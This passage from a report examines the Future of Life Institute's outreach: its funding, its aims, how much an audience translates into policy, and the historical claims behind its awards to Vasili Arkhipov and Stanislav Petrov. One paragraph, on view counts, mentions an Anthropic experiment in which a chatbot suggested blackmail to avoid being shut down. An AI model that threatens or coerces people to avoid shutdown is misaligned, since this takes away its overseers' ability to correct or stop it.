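# The Future of Life Institute's public outreach: its award, podcast and creative contests

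## What the Future of Life Institute is and why it does public outreach

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a US non-profit organisation that works to reduce large-scale risks from artificial intelligence (AI), biotechnology and nuclear weapons. It makes grants, argues for laws and treaties, and tries to influence how the public sees these technologies. It is best known for its short films about autonomous weapons and its open letters, including a March 2023 call to pause the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. It also gives an award to people who made the world safer, runs an interview podcast, and holds contests for stories, films and art about futures with AI.

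### Founders, work and money

FLI's founders also make up its board. The Future of Life Institute's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) lists five of them. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is the chair, and Anthony Aguirre is chief executive. Jaan Tallinn, an early employee of Skype, had already helped to found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge University. Victoria Krakovna coordinated the volunteers who ran FLI at first, and Meia Chita-Tegmark is the board's secretary. The founders sought an audience from the start. They held a launch event at MIT in May 2014, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Our history*. The actor Alan Alda chaired the launch panel, which discussed genetics, AI and how scientists can argue for safe technology, according to CSER's *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in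 Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014).

Paid staff have replaced the volunteers, and numbered more than 35 in November 2026 by FLI's own count. Seven people make up the communications team. They produce videos and articles, run social media accounts, work with journalists and manage the award, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Communications*. Recently they have also run a national advertising campaign and a one-day assembly in Washington for more than 650 "leaders & advocates". A separate Futures team, formed in 2024, works with storytelling and imagined scenarios, so FLI's public work spans more than one department.

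FLI appears to have ample money. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made a very large gift, part of which serves as an endowment. FLI spent $46.2 million in 2025, including more than half on grants to other charities and $5.8 million on media and outreach, excluding staff pay, according to its *Finances*. The 2024 report lists $2.1 million for "scientific and technical education and outreach", out of a total of $17.4 million. FLI sorted the 2024 figures by programme and the 2025 figures by type of expense, so they don't show how fast outreach spending grew.

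The Future of Life Institute's audited *Financial Statements* show that $45.2 million of its $45.4 million in 2025 revenue came from the Lightcone Foundation, a related non-profit whose board includes FLI's executive director. FLI can therefore keep operating without pleasing many donors, but few outsiders can make their funding conditional on proof that its outreach works.

FLI refuses donations from AI companies and governments. Tallinn, who has donated to FLI, was an early investor in the AI company Anthropic, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026).

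### Three terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A permanent worldwide tyranny would count even if everybody survived it, but a war that killed millions would not if the survivors could rebuild. FLI is concerned that AI, biotechnology or nuclear weapons could cause an existential catastrophe. This view is disputed in the case of AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April 2026 that most AI experts in academia and industry saw no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species.

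Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Superintelligence means AI that outperforms the best human experts at a very wide range of tasks.

People, including those at FLI, use "AGI" and "superintelligence" loosely. In the notes to one of its podcast episodes, FLI described AGI as a system more capable than a human at all tasks, which is closer to superintelligence. The podcast Clearer Thinking (2026) used almost the same description for superintelligence. This makes public opinion harder to measure, since two people who both say they fear "AGI" may have different machines in mind.

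### Officials and the public

FLI does a good deal of lobbying, which means asking officials directly for a decision, and usually calls it policy advocacy. For instance, Tegmark testified to the European Parliament on AI regulation in 2022 and briefed members of the US Congress on deepfakes in 2024. FLI's *Our mission* lists this work separately from "outreach and education", which is also aimed at engineers and the general public.

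The effect of a public film on law is harder to check than the effect of lobbying. A lobbyist makes a specific request to a few people and can often compare it with the text of the resulting bill. A film reaches a large, mostly anonymous audience that cannot change the law directly, so any effect has to come through voters, journalists or people who change careers, perhaps years later.

Georgiana Gilgallon, a former communications director of FLI, gave about the most explicit reason for its public outreach. She aimed to improve media narratives about extreme threats so that society would see those threats more constructively and become more willing to support efforts against them, according to CSER's *Georgiana Gilgallon*. This reasoning depends on each step leading to the next. Gilgallon was also a visiting researcher at CSER, where she was to work with Lara Mani, who was building an evidence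 base for ways of communicating about global risk. This suggests that someone at FLI thought it was still unclear whether such outreach works.

Some of FLI's outreach reaches both the public and policymakers. *Slaughterbots*, its 2017 film about autonomous weapons, spread widely on YouTube, and diplomats saw it at a United Nations weapons meeting in Geneva the month it was released. Such a film could in principle affect a treaty without changing public opinion.

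### The reasons FLI gives

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) explained its reasons for public outreach most fully in early 2022, when it announced a contest for hopeful visions of a future with AGI. It posted the announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good.

FLI's argument in the post was partly about the psychology of warnings. A vivid picture of disaster makes the disaster easy to imagine, and people may then respond to the possibility of it and pay little attention to the probability. They may come to oppose the technology outright. FLI argued that reassurance does little to help, because people who hear only that much can be done to lower the odds still have no reason to accept any risk. A speaker also has to describe the potential benefits. FLI conceded that it found this hard, because so few people had worked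 out what a good future with AGI might contain.

Encouraging hope was also a goal in its own right. The founders' 2014 mission statement included "optimistic visions of the future", and FLI now describes such visions as an "antidote to prevailing defeatism". The practical argument is that people can't work towards a future they haven't imagined. FLI's *Envisioning Positive Futures with Technology* goes further and asserts that storytelling has a significant impact on what people believe about technology. It supports this with the example of *Star Trek*, which is suggestive but doesn't measure the effect.

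FLI also hoped the contest would suggest real policies, since contestants had to explain how their imagined world had avoided wars and kept AGI under control. It said that several of its policy projects had begun at a similar event in 2019, but did not name them. It also hoped to meet collaborators outside its usual network, especially artists and writers. These aims are more modest than changing public opinion and easier to achieve, because one good policy idea would meet the first even if hardly anyone read the entries.

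FLI's message has hardened since 2022. In October 2025 it issued an open letter calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* now describe AI development as reckless and list harm to children and job losses alongside the danger of uncontrollable machines. The 2022 post warned that public opposition to a technology was one of the hazards, but FLI now wants such opposition, at least to superintelligence. It still follows the other half of its own advice by pairing the warning with a promise of safe and useful AI tools, though a campaign for hope would measure success differently from a campaign for a ban.

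### From audience to policy

Five steps separate an audience from a change in policy. Each needs its own kind of evidence.

1. Reach is how many people saw or heard something. View counts, downloads and audience figures are evidence here, and they are better evidence if they separate individual people from repeat plays.
2. Understanding is whether those people grasped the message. A researcher could test it with factual questions, put both to viewers and to similar people who had not watched.
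3. Attitude is which side people take. The best evidence is an experiment that assigns people at random to see the material or something unrelated, then asks both groups the same questions, ideally again some weeks later.
4. Salience is how important people think the issue is compared with others. Researchers can ask people to rank their concerns, or to name the country's biggest problem without a list to choose from.
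5. Action or policy is what people or governments then do. Here the evidence would be letters, votes, donations or laws, together with some reason to think the outreach contributed, such as an official's own account of what prompted a decision.

Outreach does not always follow this sequence. A film, for example, may persuade one well-placed official and skip the middle three steps. Most public outreach, though, needs every step to succeed to have its effect, and the first step is by far the easiest to document.

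The number of people who watch a video can reveal little about how it affected them. For example, Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety called Species, made a video about an experiment in which an Anthropic chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Few people watched until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail in Anthropic's paper. The video then reached 10 million views, evidently in large part because of that one word. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported no effect beyond the view count, and viewers may have come away alarmed, well informed or merely entertained.

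The Future of Life Institute's published view counts for *Slaughterbots* differ. Its account of its history gives over 100 million views across channels for that film alone, while its communications page gives more than 75 million for the film and its sequel together.

The later effects of outreach are usually hard to attribute to it. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of the US voters surveyed opposed companies building superintelligent AI. This fits FLI's hopes, but a single poll can't show why voters hold that view.

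A majority opinion also doesn't imply that people care much, since someone can tell a pollster that superintelligence is a bad idea and never think of it again. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships.

Outreach can fail to change the law even when it seems to have built support. In 2024, FLI claimed "unprecedented bipartisan support" for SB 1047, a Californian bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models, but the governor vetoed it.

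The US midterm elections of November 2026 look more like a success, and FLI welcomed them as one. In *The pro-human movement is winning* (Kleinman, 2026), its head of US policy wrote that voters had embraced candidates who ran on regulating AI. He may be right about the voters, but the grievances he listed were chatbot companions for children, the replacement of workers and unwanted data centres. TIME's August profile, *Max Tegmark* (2026), likewise attributed the change in public mood to worries about jobs, data centres and children's use of AI. None of these worries is about extinction, and people can have all of them without having seen an FLI film.

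FLI's opponents also credit the movement with influence. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, has blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' dislike of AI. But both camps have a motive to make the campaigners look powerful, so their agreement is weak evidence of that influence. Outreach may also turn some people against AI safety. Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI & Digital Policy, argues that the money behind the rival camps has polarised policymakers, so that some now push back against AI safety as such.

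The efforts to hold against these five steps began in the following order:

- 2015: the Future of Life Institute Podcast
- 2017: the Future of Life Award
- 2022: the worldbuilding contest, in which entrants constructed detailed, consistent imagined worlds with AGI
- 2024: the Superintelligence Imagined contest
- 2025: the Keep the Future Human contest
- 2025: the Digital Media Accelerator, which funds online creators

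## The first awards: Vasili Arkhipov and Stanislav Petrov

The Future of Life Award is a $50,000 prize for people who helped make the present much better or safer and received little recognition at the time. FLI gave the first two awards to Soviet officers who had stayed calm during Cold War nuclear scares. Vasili Arkhipov, who won in 2017, was aboard a submarine that the US Navy hunted during the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis. Stanislav Petrov, who won in 2018, was on duty at an early-warning centre near Moscow in 1983 when its computers reported an American missile attack.

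FLI has written that both men single-handedly prevented nuclear war. Historians and weapons specialists are less sure. They disagree about what happened on Arkhipov's submarine, and in Petrov's case they mainly dispute what would have happened if he had decided differently.

### Rules and money

Jaan Tallinn, one of FLI's founders, pays for the prize. Anyone can nominate a candidate through a form on FLI's website, with up to 2,000 words to explain how the person helped to save thousands or millions of lives, or otherwise made today "dramatically better", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Future Of Life Award*. A nominator whose candidate wins receives $3,000. Someone who passes the call on to the eventual nominator gets a credit on the website. FLI also invites researchers to apply for grants to investigate possible winners.

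FLI makes the final choice itself and asks for evidence "where possible". That is a loose standard for a prize that depends on historical claims, some of them about secret military events.

Candidates must have received little recognition at the time of the deed, but later fame does not disqualify them. Both Soviet officers were already well known to people interested in nuclear history. Petrov was the subject of a documentary, and American public television had broadcast a film about Arkhipov in 2012. FLI acknowledges that it knew of the two men only because a few journalists had uncovered their stories. The awards mainly added to the publicity they had already received, and came with prize money.

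The money came too late for either man to spend. Arkhipov died in 1998 and Petrov in 2017, so FLI paid their families.

### The ceremonies in London and New York

FLI held each ceremony on the anniversary of the event it honoured, which gave newspapers a reason to run the story that day. The first took place on 27 October 2017 at the Institution of Engineering and Technology in London. Arkhipov's daughter Elena and grandson Sergei flew in to accept the award from Max Tegmark. Tegmark called Arkhipov "arguably the most important person in modern history", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Future Of Life Award 2017* (2017). Elena said her father "always thought that he did what he had to do" and never regarded it as heroism.

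Tallinn used the occasion to say that this century would probably bring technologies even more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and that the world would badly need more people like Arkhipov. FLI hoped the award would start conversations about existential risk and the people who work to reduce it.

The ceremony for Petrov took place on 26 September 2018 at the Museum of Mathematics in New York. His daughter Elena collected the award with her husband. His son Dmitry was absent, for which Tegmark (2018) blamed the US government in *$50,000 Award to Stanislav Petrov for helping avert WWIII*. Tegmark wrote in the headline that the United States had denied Dmitry a visa, but in the text he wrote that the embassy had delayed it and that Dmitry then missed his flight. He told the audience that the episode reflected frosty relations between the United States and Russia, which he thought made an accidental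 nuclear war more likely.

The ceremony included tributes from Ban Ki-moon, a former secretary-general of the United Nations, and Beatrice Fihn, who led the campaign that won the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize for its work on a treaty banning nuclear weapons. The mathematician Hannah Fry took part and argued that some automated decisions still need a human in the loop. An executive producer of the Petrov documentary also attended, a week before the film's digital release.

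According to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), The Times, The Guardian, The Independent and The Atlantic covered the 2017 award, and Vox, the Daily Mail and the Daily Star covered the 2018 award. That is good coverage for a new prize from a small non-profit, though without audience figures it is hard to know how many people it reached. The Guardian called Arkhipov the officer "who averted nuclear war" in its headline, repeating FLI's central claim without qualification.

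### The hunt for submarine B-59

Four Soviet diesel submarines left the Kola Bay, in the Arctic, on 1 October 1962 for the Cuban port of Mariel, where the Soviet Union planned to build a naval base. Each had 22 torpedoes, one of which carried a nuclear warhead about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The US Navy did not know about the warheads.

Valentin Savitsky was the captain of the submarine B-59. Arkhipov was aboard as chief of staff of the brigade to which all four submarines belonged, though popular retellings sometimes wrongly describe him as commander of the flotilla. *Confrontation in the Sargasso Sea* (Drent, 2003), which compares Russian recollections with US Navy records, reports that he held the same rank as Savitsky and shared command with him.

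On 22 October President Kennedy announced a naval blockade, which he called a "quarantine", to stop the Soviet Union from sending more weapons to Cuba. The US Navy planned to order unidentified submarines to the surface by dropping small explosive charges from ships and aircraft. A submarine that heard them was supposed to come up heading east. Washington sent this procedure to the Soviet government.

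It is uncertain whether the procedure reached B-59. Drent wrote that Savitsky had received it in a radio broadcast from Moscow. But Soviet submarine commanders told interviewers that they never got it, according to the National Security Archive (2012), a research institute in Washington that collects declassified documents. A captain who had never heard of the signal would have had much better reason to think the explosions were an attack.

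An American patrol aircraft spotted B-59 on the surface at dusk on 25 October, about 350 miles southwest of Bermuda. Early on 27 October, aircraft from the carrier Randolph used floating listening devices to find the submarine again and began dropping charges. Helicopters joined them, followed by three destroyers, which also dropped charges. According to Drent, the hunters kept B-59 underwater for 18 hours.

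Some of the explosions may have been stronger than the Navy intended. John Peterson, a lieutenant on the destroyer Beale, said in 2002 that his crew resented having to use practice charges that only made a bang. They packed hand grenades into toilet-roll tubes, which held the pins in place until the cardboard fell apart in the water, so that the grenades went off next to the hull. The Guardian reported this in 2022, in an article that the National Security Archive has reproduced.

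Vadim Orlov, who led a group of nine radio-intercept specialists on board, recalled temperatures of 45 to 50°C, and up to 60°C in the engine compartment. The batteries were almost flat and only the emergency lights worked. Carbon dioxide had built up to a dangerous level, and officers on duty fainted one after another. The explosions felt like a sledgehammer hitting a metal barrel with the crew inside, according to the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov*. Savitsky could not reach Moscow to find out whether a war had begun.

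B-59 surfaced in the dark that evening. American destroyers surrounded it while aircraft flew over with bright lights and took photographs. The crew recharged the batteries and waited. On 29 October the submarine dived without warning and got away.

The logs and cables of the American ships and aircraft support this outline, except for the conditions inside the submarine. The Americans could not hear what Savitsky ordered or what Arkhipov said to him, so historians depend on the memories of Soviet submariners for both.

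### What the submariners remembered

Orlov's story was the first to become public. The Russian journalist Alexander Mozgovoi interviewed him for a newspaper article in 1995 and later for a book. In Orlov's telling, the dangerous moment came under water, after an unusually strong explosion. Savitsky lost his temper and told the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo to make it ready. He shouted that the war might already have started up there and that "We're going to blast them now". The crew would die, he said, but they would sink the Americans too. Then he calmed down, talked to Arkhipov and Ivan Maslennikov, the political officer, and decided to surface.

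FLI's account for the 2017 award resembles Orlov's but adds a veto. In its announcement, FLI wrote that Savitsky wanted to launch the weapon and Arkhipov, "with the power of veto, said no". In the published translation, Orlov said that Savitsky "was able to rein in his wrath", and he mentioned Arkhipov only as one of two officers whom the captain consulted before surfacing. Arkhipov may well have dissuaded Savitsky during that conversation, but Orlov did not say so.

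The stronger reading appeared as early as 2002, when Burr and Blanton summarised Orlov's account for the National Security Archive in *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* and wrote that Arkhipov had calmed Savitsky down. But they described Orlov's claim about Savitsky's order as controversial, and reported that the other submarine commanders did not believe he would have given it. Orlov himself thought the main danger was an accident, because exhausted men were handling failing equipment.

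Arkhipov's only known public account of the incident was at a conference in Moscow ten months before he died. In *Presentation at the Conference on the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Arkhipov (1997) said the danger came after B-59 had surfaced. He said American planes passed 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower, the raised structure where the officers stood, shining searchlights and firing more than 300 cannon shells. A captain might have ordered an emergency dive "instinctively", and once the submarine was under water nobody would have asked whether the plane had really been aiming at it. "That is war," Arkhipov told the audience. But the light had blinded Savitsky, who "physically could not give any orders". When he could see again, it was clear that the plane was firing past the submarine.

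Arkhipov described no order to ready the nuclear torpedo and claimed no part in the outcome. But he had reasons to leave things out. He clearly wanted to defend the navy's reputation, and he began by attacking Mozgovoi's 1995 article as part of a plan to destroy the Soviet armed forces. The National Security Archive (2022) treats the talk as implicit confirmation that Savitsky could have used the nuclear torpedo. That seems fair, since Arkhipov did raise the possibility of a mistaken attack. However, he came closer to denying than confirming that Savitsky ordered the torpedo readied, because he said Savitsky could not give any orders.

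Ryurik Ketov gave a more dramatic account of the same few minutes on the surface when he spoke to Svetlana Savranskaya, a researcher at the Archive, in July 2012. He said that Savitsky panicked and believed the war had begun. Savitsky called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo, then tried to get down from the conning tower, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling and not attacking, called Savitsky back and calmed him, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

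Ketov commanded B-4, another of the four submarines, so he was not there and must have heard the story from someone else. His testimony is still interesting because he was one of the commanders who, according to Burr and Blanton, had not believed in the order. By 2012 he may have learned more, and he may also have become more willing to talk about an incident the commanders had tried to keep quiet for almost 40 years.

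For his book *Nuclear Folly*, the historian Serhii Plokhy drew on the memories of Anatoly Leonenko, a torpedo officer aboard B-59, and the navigator Viktor Mikhailov. According to a summary of the book in Peace News, a British pacifist magazine, both men recalled that Savitsky gave an order under water and then changed his mind, which fits Orlov's account. Leonenko also described an order given on the surface. A plane had flown past, apparently firing, and Savitsky hurried below and told the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo for use against the destroyer Cony. The signals officer tried to follow but got stuck in the conning tower with his searchlight. Arkhipov, still on the bridge, saw the Cony flash an apology for the plane's behaviour and shouted down to stop. The crew then closed the torpedo tube doors.

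Ketov and Leonenko agree that the signals officer got stuck, but they disagree about what difference this made. In Ketov's version, the officer kept Savitsky from getting below, so nobody in the torpedo room heard the order. In Leonenko's version, Savitsky was already below, and the delay gave Arkhipov time to notice the American signal. The torpedo doors also matter here, because if the crew had to close them, somebody had already started to carry out the order.

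Even the gunfire is in dispute. Drent did not find it credible that the Tracker aircraft had used machine guns, because they carried none and the crews' reports after their flights mentioned no firing. Sherwin, a historian who had served in an American anti-submarine squadron in 1962, disagreed in *The Cuban Missile Crisis Revisited*. He had no trouble believing that frustrated young airmen had fired near the submarine against orders. Leonenko remembered a different type of plane, a Neptune. Gary Slaughter, who worked the signal light on the Cony, recalled that the Neptune dropped devices that gave off blinding flashes for its cameras. Men who had just come up from a dark submarine might have mistaken the flashes for shellfire, though no one has shown that they did.

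### How much the testimony can prove

Four former submariners, three of whom were on B-59, reported that Savitsky called for the nuclear torpedo, so an order of some kind seems likely. The evidence is weaker because they spoke decades after 1962, and those who came forward after 1995 could have absorbed parts of Orlov's story from the press.

There is less evidence for what Arkhipov did. The Archive itself points out that Orlov, Ketov, Leonenko and Mikhailov did not see the exchange on the conning tower. Savitsky died before he could give a public account, and Arkhipov never claimed to have stopped anybody.

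Savranskaya (2005) used interviews with eyewitnesses and newly available Russian sources in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*. She concluded that hard conditions, poor communications and broken equipment might have led commanders to consider using nuclear weapons more than once. Sherwin relied on her research but went much further. He wrote that all the versions shared the same basic point, that without Arkhipov the submarine would have fired a nuclear torpedo at American ships. Neither Orlov's published words nor Arkhipov's talk supports that claim.

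Sergey Radchenko, a historian of Soviet foreign policy, is the most prominent doubter of the Arkhipov story. He said in Meduza's *Closer now than ever* (2024) that the evidence "is not particularly good" because it is all oral history. He had hoped to learn more from files on the crisis that the Russian Defence Ministry declassified in 2022, but he found nothing in them about the incident. He added that this "in itself doesn't prove anything", since a report from the submarine might still exist.

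His caution about the missing paperwork is sensible. The ministry released a little over 30 documents, mainly about the plan to send missiles and troops to Cuba, according to the Wilson Center's *Blundering on the Brink*. Such files would not necessarily mention a quarrel aboard one submarine, and the records of the submarine operation remain largely closed.

In December 1962, the commanders drafted a report on their voyage for a debriefing in Moscow, and Ketov later gave Savranskaya a copy. The report does not mention an incident on B-59. The Archive infers that the commanders meant to keep the incident secret. They had a strong motive to do so, but if an omission counts as a sign of concealment, it is hard to see what record could count against the story. Radchenko is right that the story still rests on memory, but he understates how many people remembered it when he calls it a single piece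 of oral history.

### From a torpedo to a nuclear war

Even if Savitsky ordered the torpedo readied and Arkhipov talked him out of it, at least three more things would have to be true for Arkhipov to have prevented a nuclear war.

- **Savitsky would not have stopped on his own.** Orlov's account suggests that he could, since it has the captain master his own anger. Leonenko and Mikhailov also recalled that he changed his mind under water.
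- **The crew could and would have fired.** Savranskaya told The Guardian that two other officers had to confirm an order from Savitsky, which would have given Arkhipov something like a veto. Mozgovoi's sources told him that nuclear torpedoes required a special order from the defence minister. The National Security Archive, on the other hand, describes spoken instructions that let captains use them if an American attack holed the hull.
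- **The United States would have replied with nuclear weapons, and the exchange would have spread.** Burr and Blanton took a nuclear response for granted, and Plokhy's view in the Big Issue is that Kennedy would have had few other options.

An episode on another submarine suggests there were several barriers to firing. Nikolai Shumkov, the captain of B-130, ordered his crew to prepare torpedoes, including the nuclear one, while American destroyers were dropping charges nearby. The officer responsible for the nuclear torpedo warned him that they could not arm it without permission from headquarters. Shumkov later told his subordinates that he had never meant to use it, "because we would go up with it if we did". Burr and Blanton took this account from a book by Peter Huchthausen, a retired US Navy captain. Drent warns that Huchthausen invented some of his dialogue, so Shumkov may not have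 said exactly this.

It is also uncertain whether a nuclear explosion at sea would have led to all-out war. Radchenko argues that neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was likely to authorise a nuclear strike deliberately. Khrushchev was horrified when Fidel Castro raised the idea, and he cabled his commander in Cuba to forbid any use of nuclear weapons. But a leader unwilling to start a nuclear war might still have answered a nuclear attack, and nobody can say with much confidence what Kennedy would have done if he had lost an aircraft carrier and thousands of sailors.

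The word "single-handedly" is the hardest part of FLI's claim to defend. If Leonenko was right, Arkhipov had help from the Cony's captain, William Morgan, who ordered the apology, and from Slaughter, who sent it. Arms Control Wonk's *Another Book on the Cuban Missile Crisis*, a review of Serhii Plokhy's book, treats Slaughter as a second hero. If the signals officer had not got stuck, Arkhipov might never have seen the message. In *A nuclear crisis is closer than you think*, Plokhy attributes the world's survival above all to "sheer luck".

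Others had credited Arkhipov with saving the world before FLI did. Thomas Blanton, the director of the National Security Archive, said in 2002 that "a guy called Vasili Arkhipov saved the world", and journalists have repeated the claim ever since. Peace News repeated it in 2012 but explained nine years later that events had been "a little more complicated", although it still believed that Arkhipov had played a key role. The evidence supports something close to this later view. Arkhipov probably helped to calm a captain who had called for a nuclear torpedo, and this may have prevented a catastrophe.

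### The false alarm of September 1983

Far more is known about the technical side of Petrov's case. By 1983 the Soviet Union had recently added satellites to its missile warning system. Its ground radars could detect incoming warheads only once they had risen above the horizon, which left the leadership perhaps 15 minutes to respond. By detecting the heat of a launch from American missile fields, the satellites could extend this to about 30 minutes. Petrov, a lieutenant colonel, was in command at the centre where officers checked the satellites' warnings before passing them on.

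Shortly after midnight on 26 September a siren sounded and a panel lit up with the word "LAUNCH". The computer rated the warning as highly reliable. More reports followed, until the system had counted five American missiles.

Sunlight probably caused the false alarm. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, reconstructed the position of the satellite on duty, Cosmos 1382, which was almost 32,000 kilometres above the Earth. At the moment of the alarm, the satellite, the Malmstrom missile base in Montana and the sun were in line. High clouds over Montana could have reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors, where it would have looked like the hot exhaust of a rocket. As more clouds caught the light, the computer would have counted more launches. This reconstruction is unconfirmed, but it explains both the timing of the alarm and the repeated warnings.

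Petrov did not know any of this. He had learned in training that an American attack would involve hundreds of missiles, and he reasoned that nobody would start a war with five. Radar and telescopes also showed nothing, according to *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025). He told his commanders by telephone that it was a false alarm. He wasn't certain, and if he was wrong, he had wasted part of the little time they had to respond.

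FLI has praised both officers for "trusting their gut instincts", which seems a slightly odd description. Petrov himself spoke of instinct, but he also had good reasons to doubt the warning. Its pattern did not fit the attack he had learned to expect, and a second source of information did not confirm it. If Ketov and Leonenko were right, Arkhipov changed the captain's mind because he had seen an American ship signalling.

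Accounts of the night differ on whether Petrov called his superiors, which affects how much credit he deserves. Forden and colleagues wrote that he "took no action", and Radchenko has the impression that Petrov decided not to inform his superiors. In Tegmark's and Korducki's versions, he rang them to report a false alarm. Their version makes more sense, because the alarm had probably gone up the chain of command automatically. Petrov later recalled that people were ringing him for information. If the General Staff already knew about the warning, keeping quiet would not have protected anyone, but calling could give them a reason to disbelieve it.

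Radchenko considers the evidence for this episode "a little bit unreliable" too. Most of the detail comes from Petrov himself, who told the story years later. But it has more outside support than the B-59 story. The positions of the satellite and the sun fit his account, and a semi-official Russian history of the early-warning system records a serious false alarm that year, although it gives the month as July.

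### Whether Petrov could have started a war

Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, accepts that the false alarm happened but doubts that it nearly led to war. "Nobody would've pressed the button," he told Korducki. He said that Petrov was an officer who monitored data, several levels below anyone who could order a launch, with the air defence command, the General Staff and the political leadership all above him. He added that the alarm reached the higher command centres without Petrov's help, that false alarms were fairly common, and that the military had procedures for checking them.

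Soviet war plans also allowed for false alarms. If the leaders had believed the warning, they would first have issued a preliminary command, which only made it possible for the system to transmit a launch order later. They would have decided to fire only after nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil. No explosion would have followed this warning, because the satellites had detected five reflections off a cloud. Ground radars would have revealed the error even sooner, since real warheads should have come into view about 15 minutes after the satellites reported the launch.

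On this view, Petrov's decision spared his superiors a quarter of an hour of alarm. It may have done somewhat more, because a false confirmation in September could have made that autumn more dangerous even if nobody fired a missile that night. If he had confirmed the attack and the leadership had issued the preliminary command, Soviet forces would have moved a step closer to launching at a time when the two countries badly misunderstood each other. Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner only weeks before, killing all 269 people aboard, and in November the Kremlin would mistake a NATO exercise for a possible prelude to an attack.

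Podvig co-wrote the 2000 article, which stated that it was unclear what arrangements for authorising a launch were in place at the time. He has evidently become more confident since then. But his argument is about how the Soviet system was supposed to work, and frightened leaders may not follow a procedure exactly. It is still a much better guide than the popular version of the story, in which one man's word alone kept a computer from setting off a nuclear launch.

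Podvig does admire what Petrov did. The Soviet military was proud that computers, not people, assessed the satellite data. Podvig says it took "courage and guts" for an officer in a rigid hierarchy to tell his superiors that the computer was wrong. Petrov also had reason to worry about the consequences for himself. Investigators later examined his conduct, and he believed they wanted to blame him for the faults of a system that the military had rushed into service.

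FLI was at first more careful in its claims about Petrov than it had been about Arkhipov. Tegmark wrote in 2018 that Petrov "helped avert" a nuclear exchange, and Anthony Aguirre, another FLI founder, said that people "might not have been alive were it not for him". The same post still credited Arkhipov with singlehandedly preventing an attack. FLI's later call for nominations made the strong claim for both men, but elsewhere on the page it used the defensible wording that they "may have prevented all-out nuclear war".

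### Honouring a decision without knowing its effect

FLI could reply that the two men still deserve their award, because people can act only on the information they have at the time. Petrov's superiors turned out to have other safeguards, but he did not know what the General Staff would do with his report and had to assume that it might matter a great deal. Arkhipov did not know whether a war had already begun. If each man did the right thing under great pressure, he deserves admiration, whatever historians conclude would have happened without him.

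This is a good defence of honouring them, but it fits less well with FLI's own criteria, which require that a person made the world better than it would otherwise have been. A brave decision that changed nothing would not qualify.

FLI could repair the argument by counting reductions in risk as well as results. According to Sherwin, Kennedy feared that a mistake during the missile crisis would kill 200 million people. If Arkhipov's intervention reduced the chance of such a war by only one percentage point, it saved two million lives on average, enough to meet FLI's standard of "thousands or millions". The one percentage point is arbitrary, but a very small change in the odds of an enormous disaster can be worth a prize. FLI could therefore say openly that the men "may have" prevented a war without weakening its case for the awards.

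By the same reasoning, however, other people would also deserve the honour. Slaughter and Morgan may have lowered the risk of war when they apologised to B-59. So may the Soviet and American officers who correctly dismissed other false alarms but never became famous. FLI has to choose somebody, and the people with the most memorable stories are a natural choice, but those stories can make it look as though the world survived because of one or two exceptional men.

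Fihn raised a related worry in her tribute to Petrov, writing that "we cannot continue relying on luck and heroes to safeguard humanity," and called for a ban on nuclear weapons. Tallinn had drawn nearly the opposite lesson in London a year earlier, when he said that the world would need more people like Arkhipov. The two ideas are compatible, since a safer system may still need sensible people in it. But the Soviet military's response to the false alarm was closer to Fihn's view. In 1984 it apparently assigned another satellite to watch the American missile fields from a different angle, so that reflected sunlight could not cause a false reading on both at once.

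## The award from 2019 to 2024: scientists, officials and campaigners

After 2018, FLI gave the award to scientists, health officials and campaigners who had worked on a problem for years, rather than to officers who had made one good decision in a crisis. Papers, resolutions and treaties record the later winners' work, so it is much easier to establish what they did than what Arkhipov said to his captain. It is still hard to tell how much each contributed to the result, because they all worked alongside many others.

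### Biological weapons

Matthew Meselson, the 2019 winner, is a Harvard molecular biologist who campaigned for the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans countries from developing or stockpiling such weapons. In 1963 he spent a summer as a consultant to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and concluded that the American biological weapons programme worked against American interests. The country already had nuclear weapons, and perfecting germ weapons would show poorer countries a cheap way to threaten cities. Meselson got a chance to press this argument in 1969, when Henry Kissinger, whom he knew from Harvard, became President Nixon's national security adviser. Nixon gave up the programme that November.

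Meselson made a good argument to the right person shortly before the decision, which is decent evidence of influence. But the Pentagon wanted a review too, many officers doubted the weapons were useful, and Britain had already proposed a treaty, so he probably strengthened a case that others were also making. FLI counts him among the Convention's "forefathers", which seems fair. Its claim that the Convention "has prevented" this form of warfare is harder to defend, because the treaty has no inspectors and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme.

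Since Meselson relied heavily on private access to officials, his story is a better argument for lobbying than for public outreach.

### Smallpox

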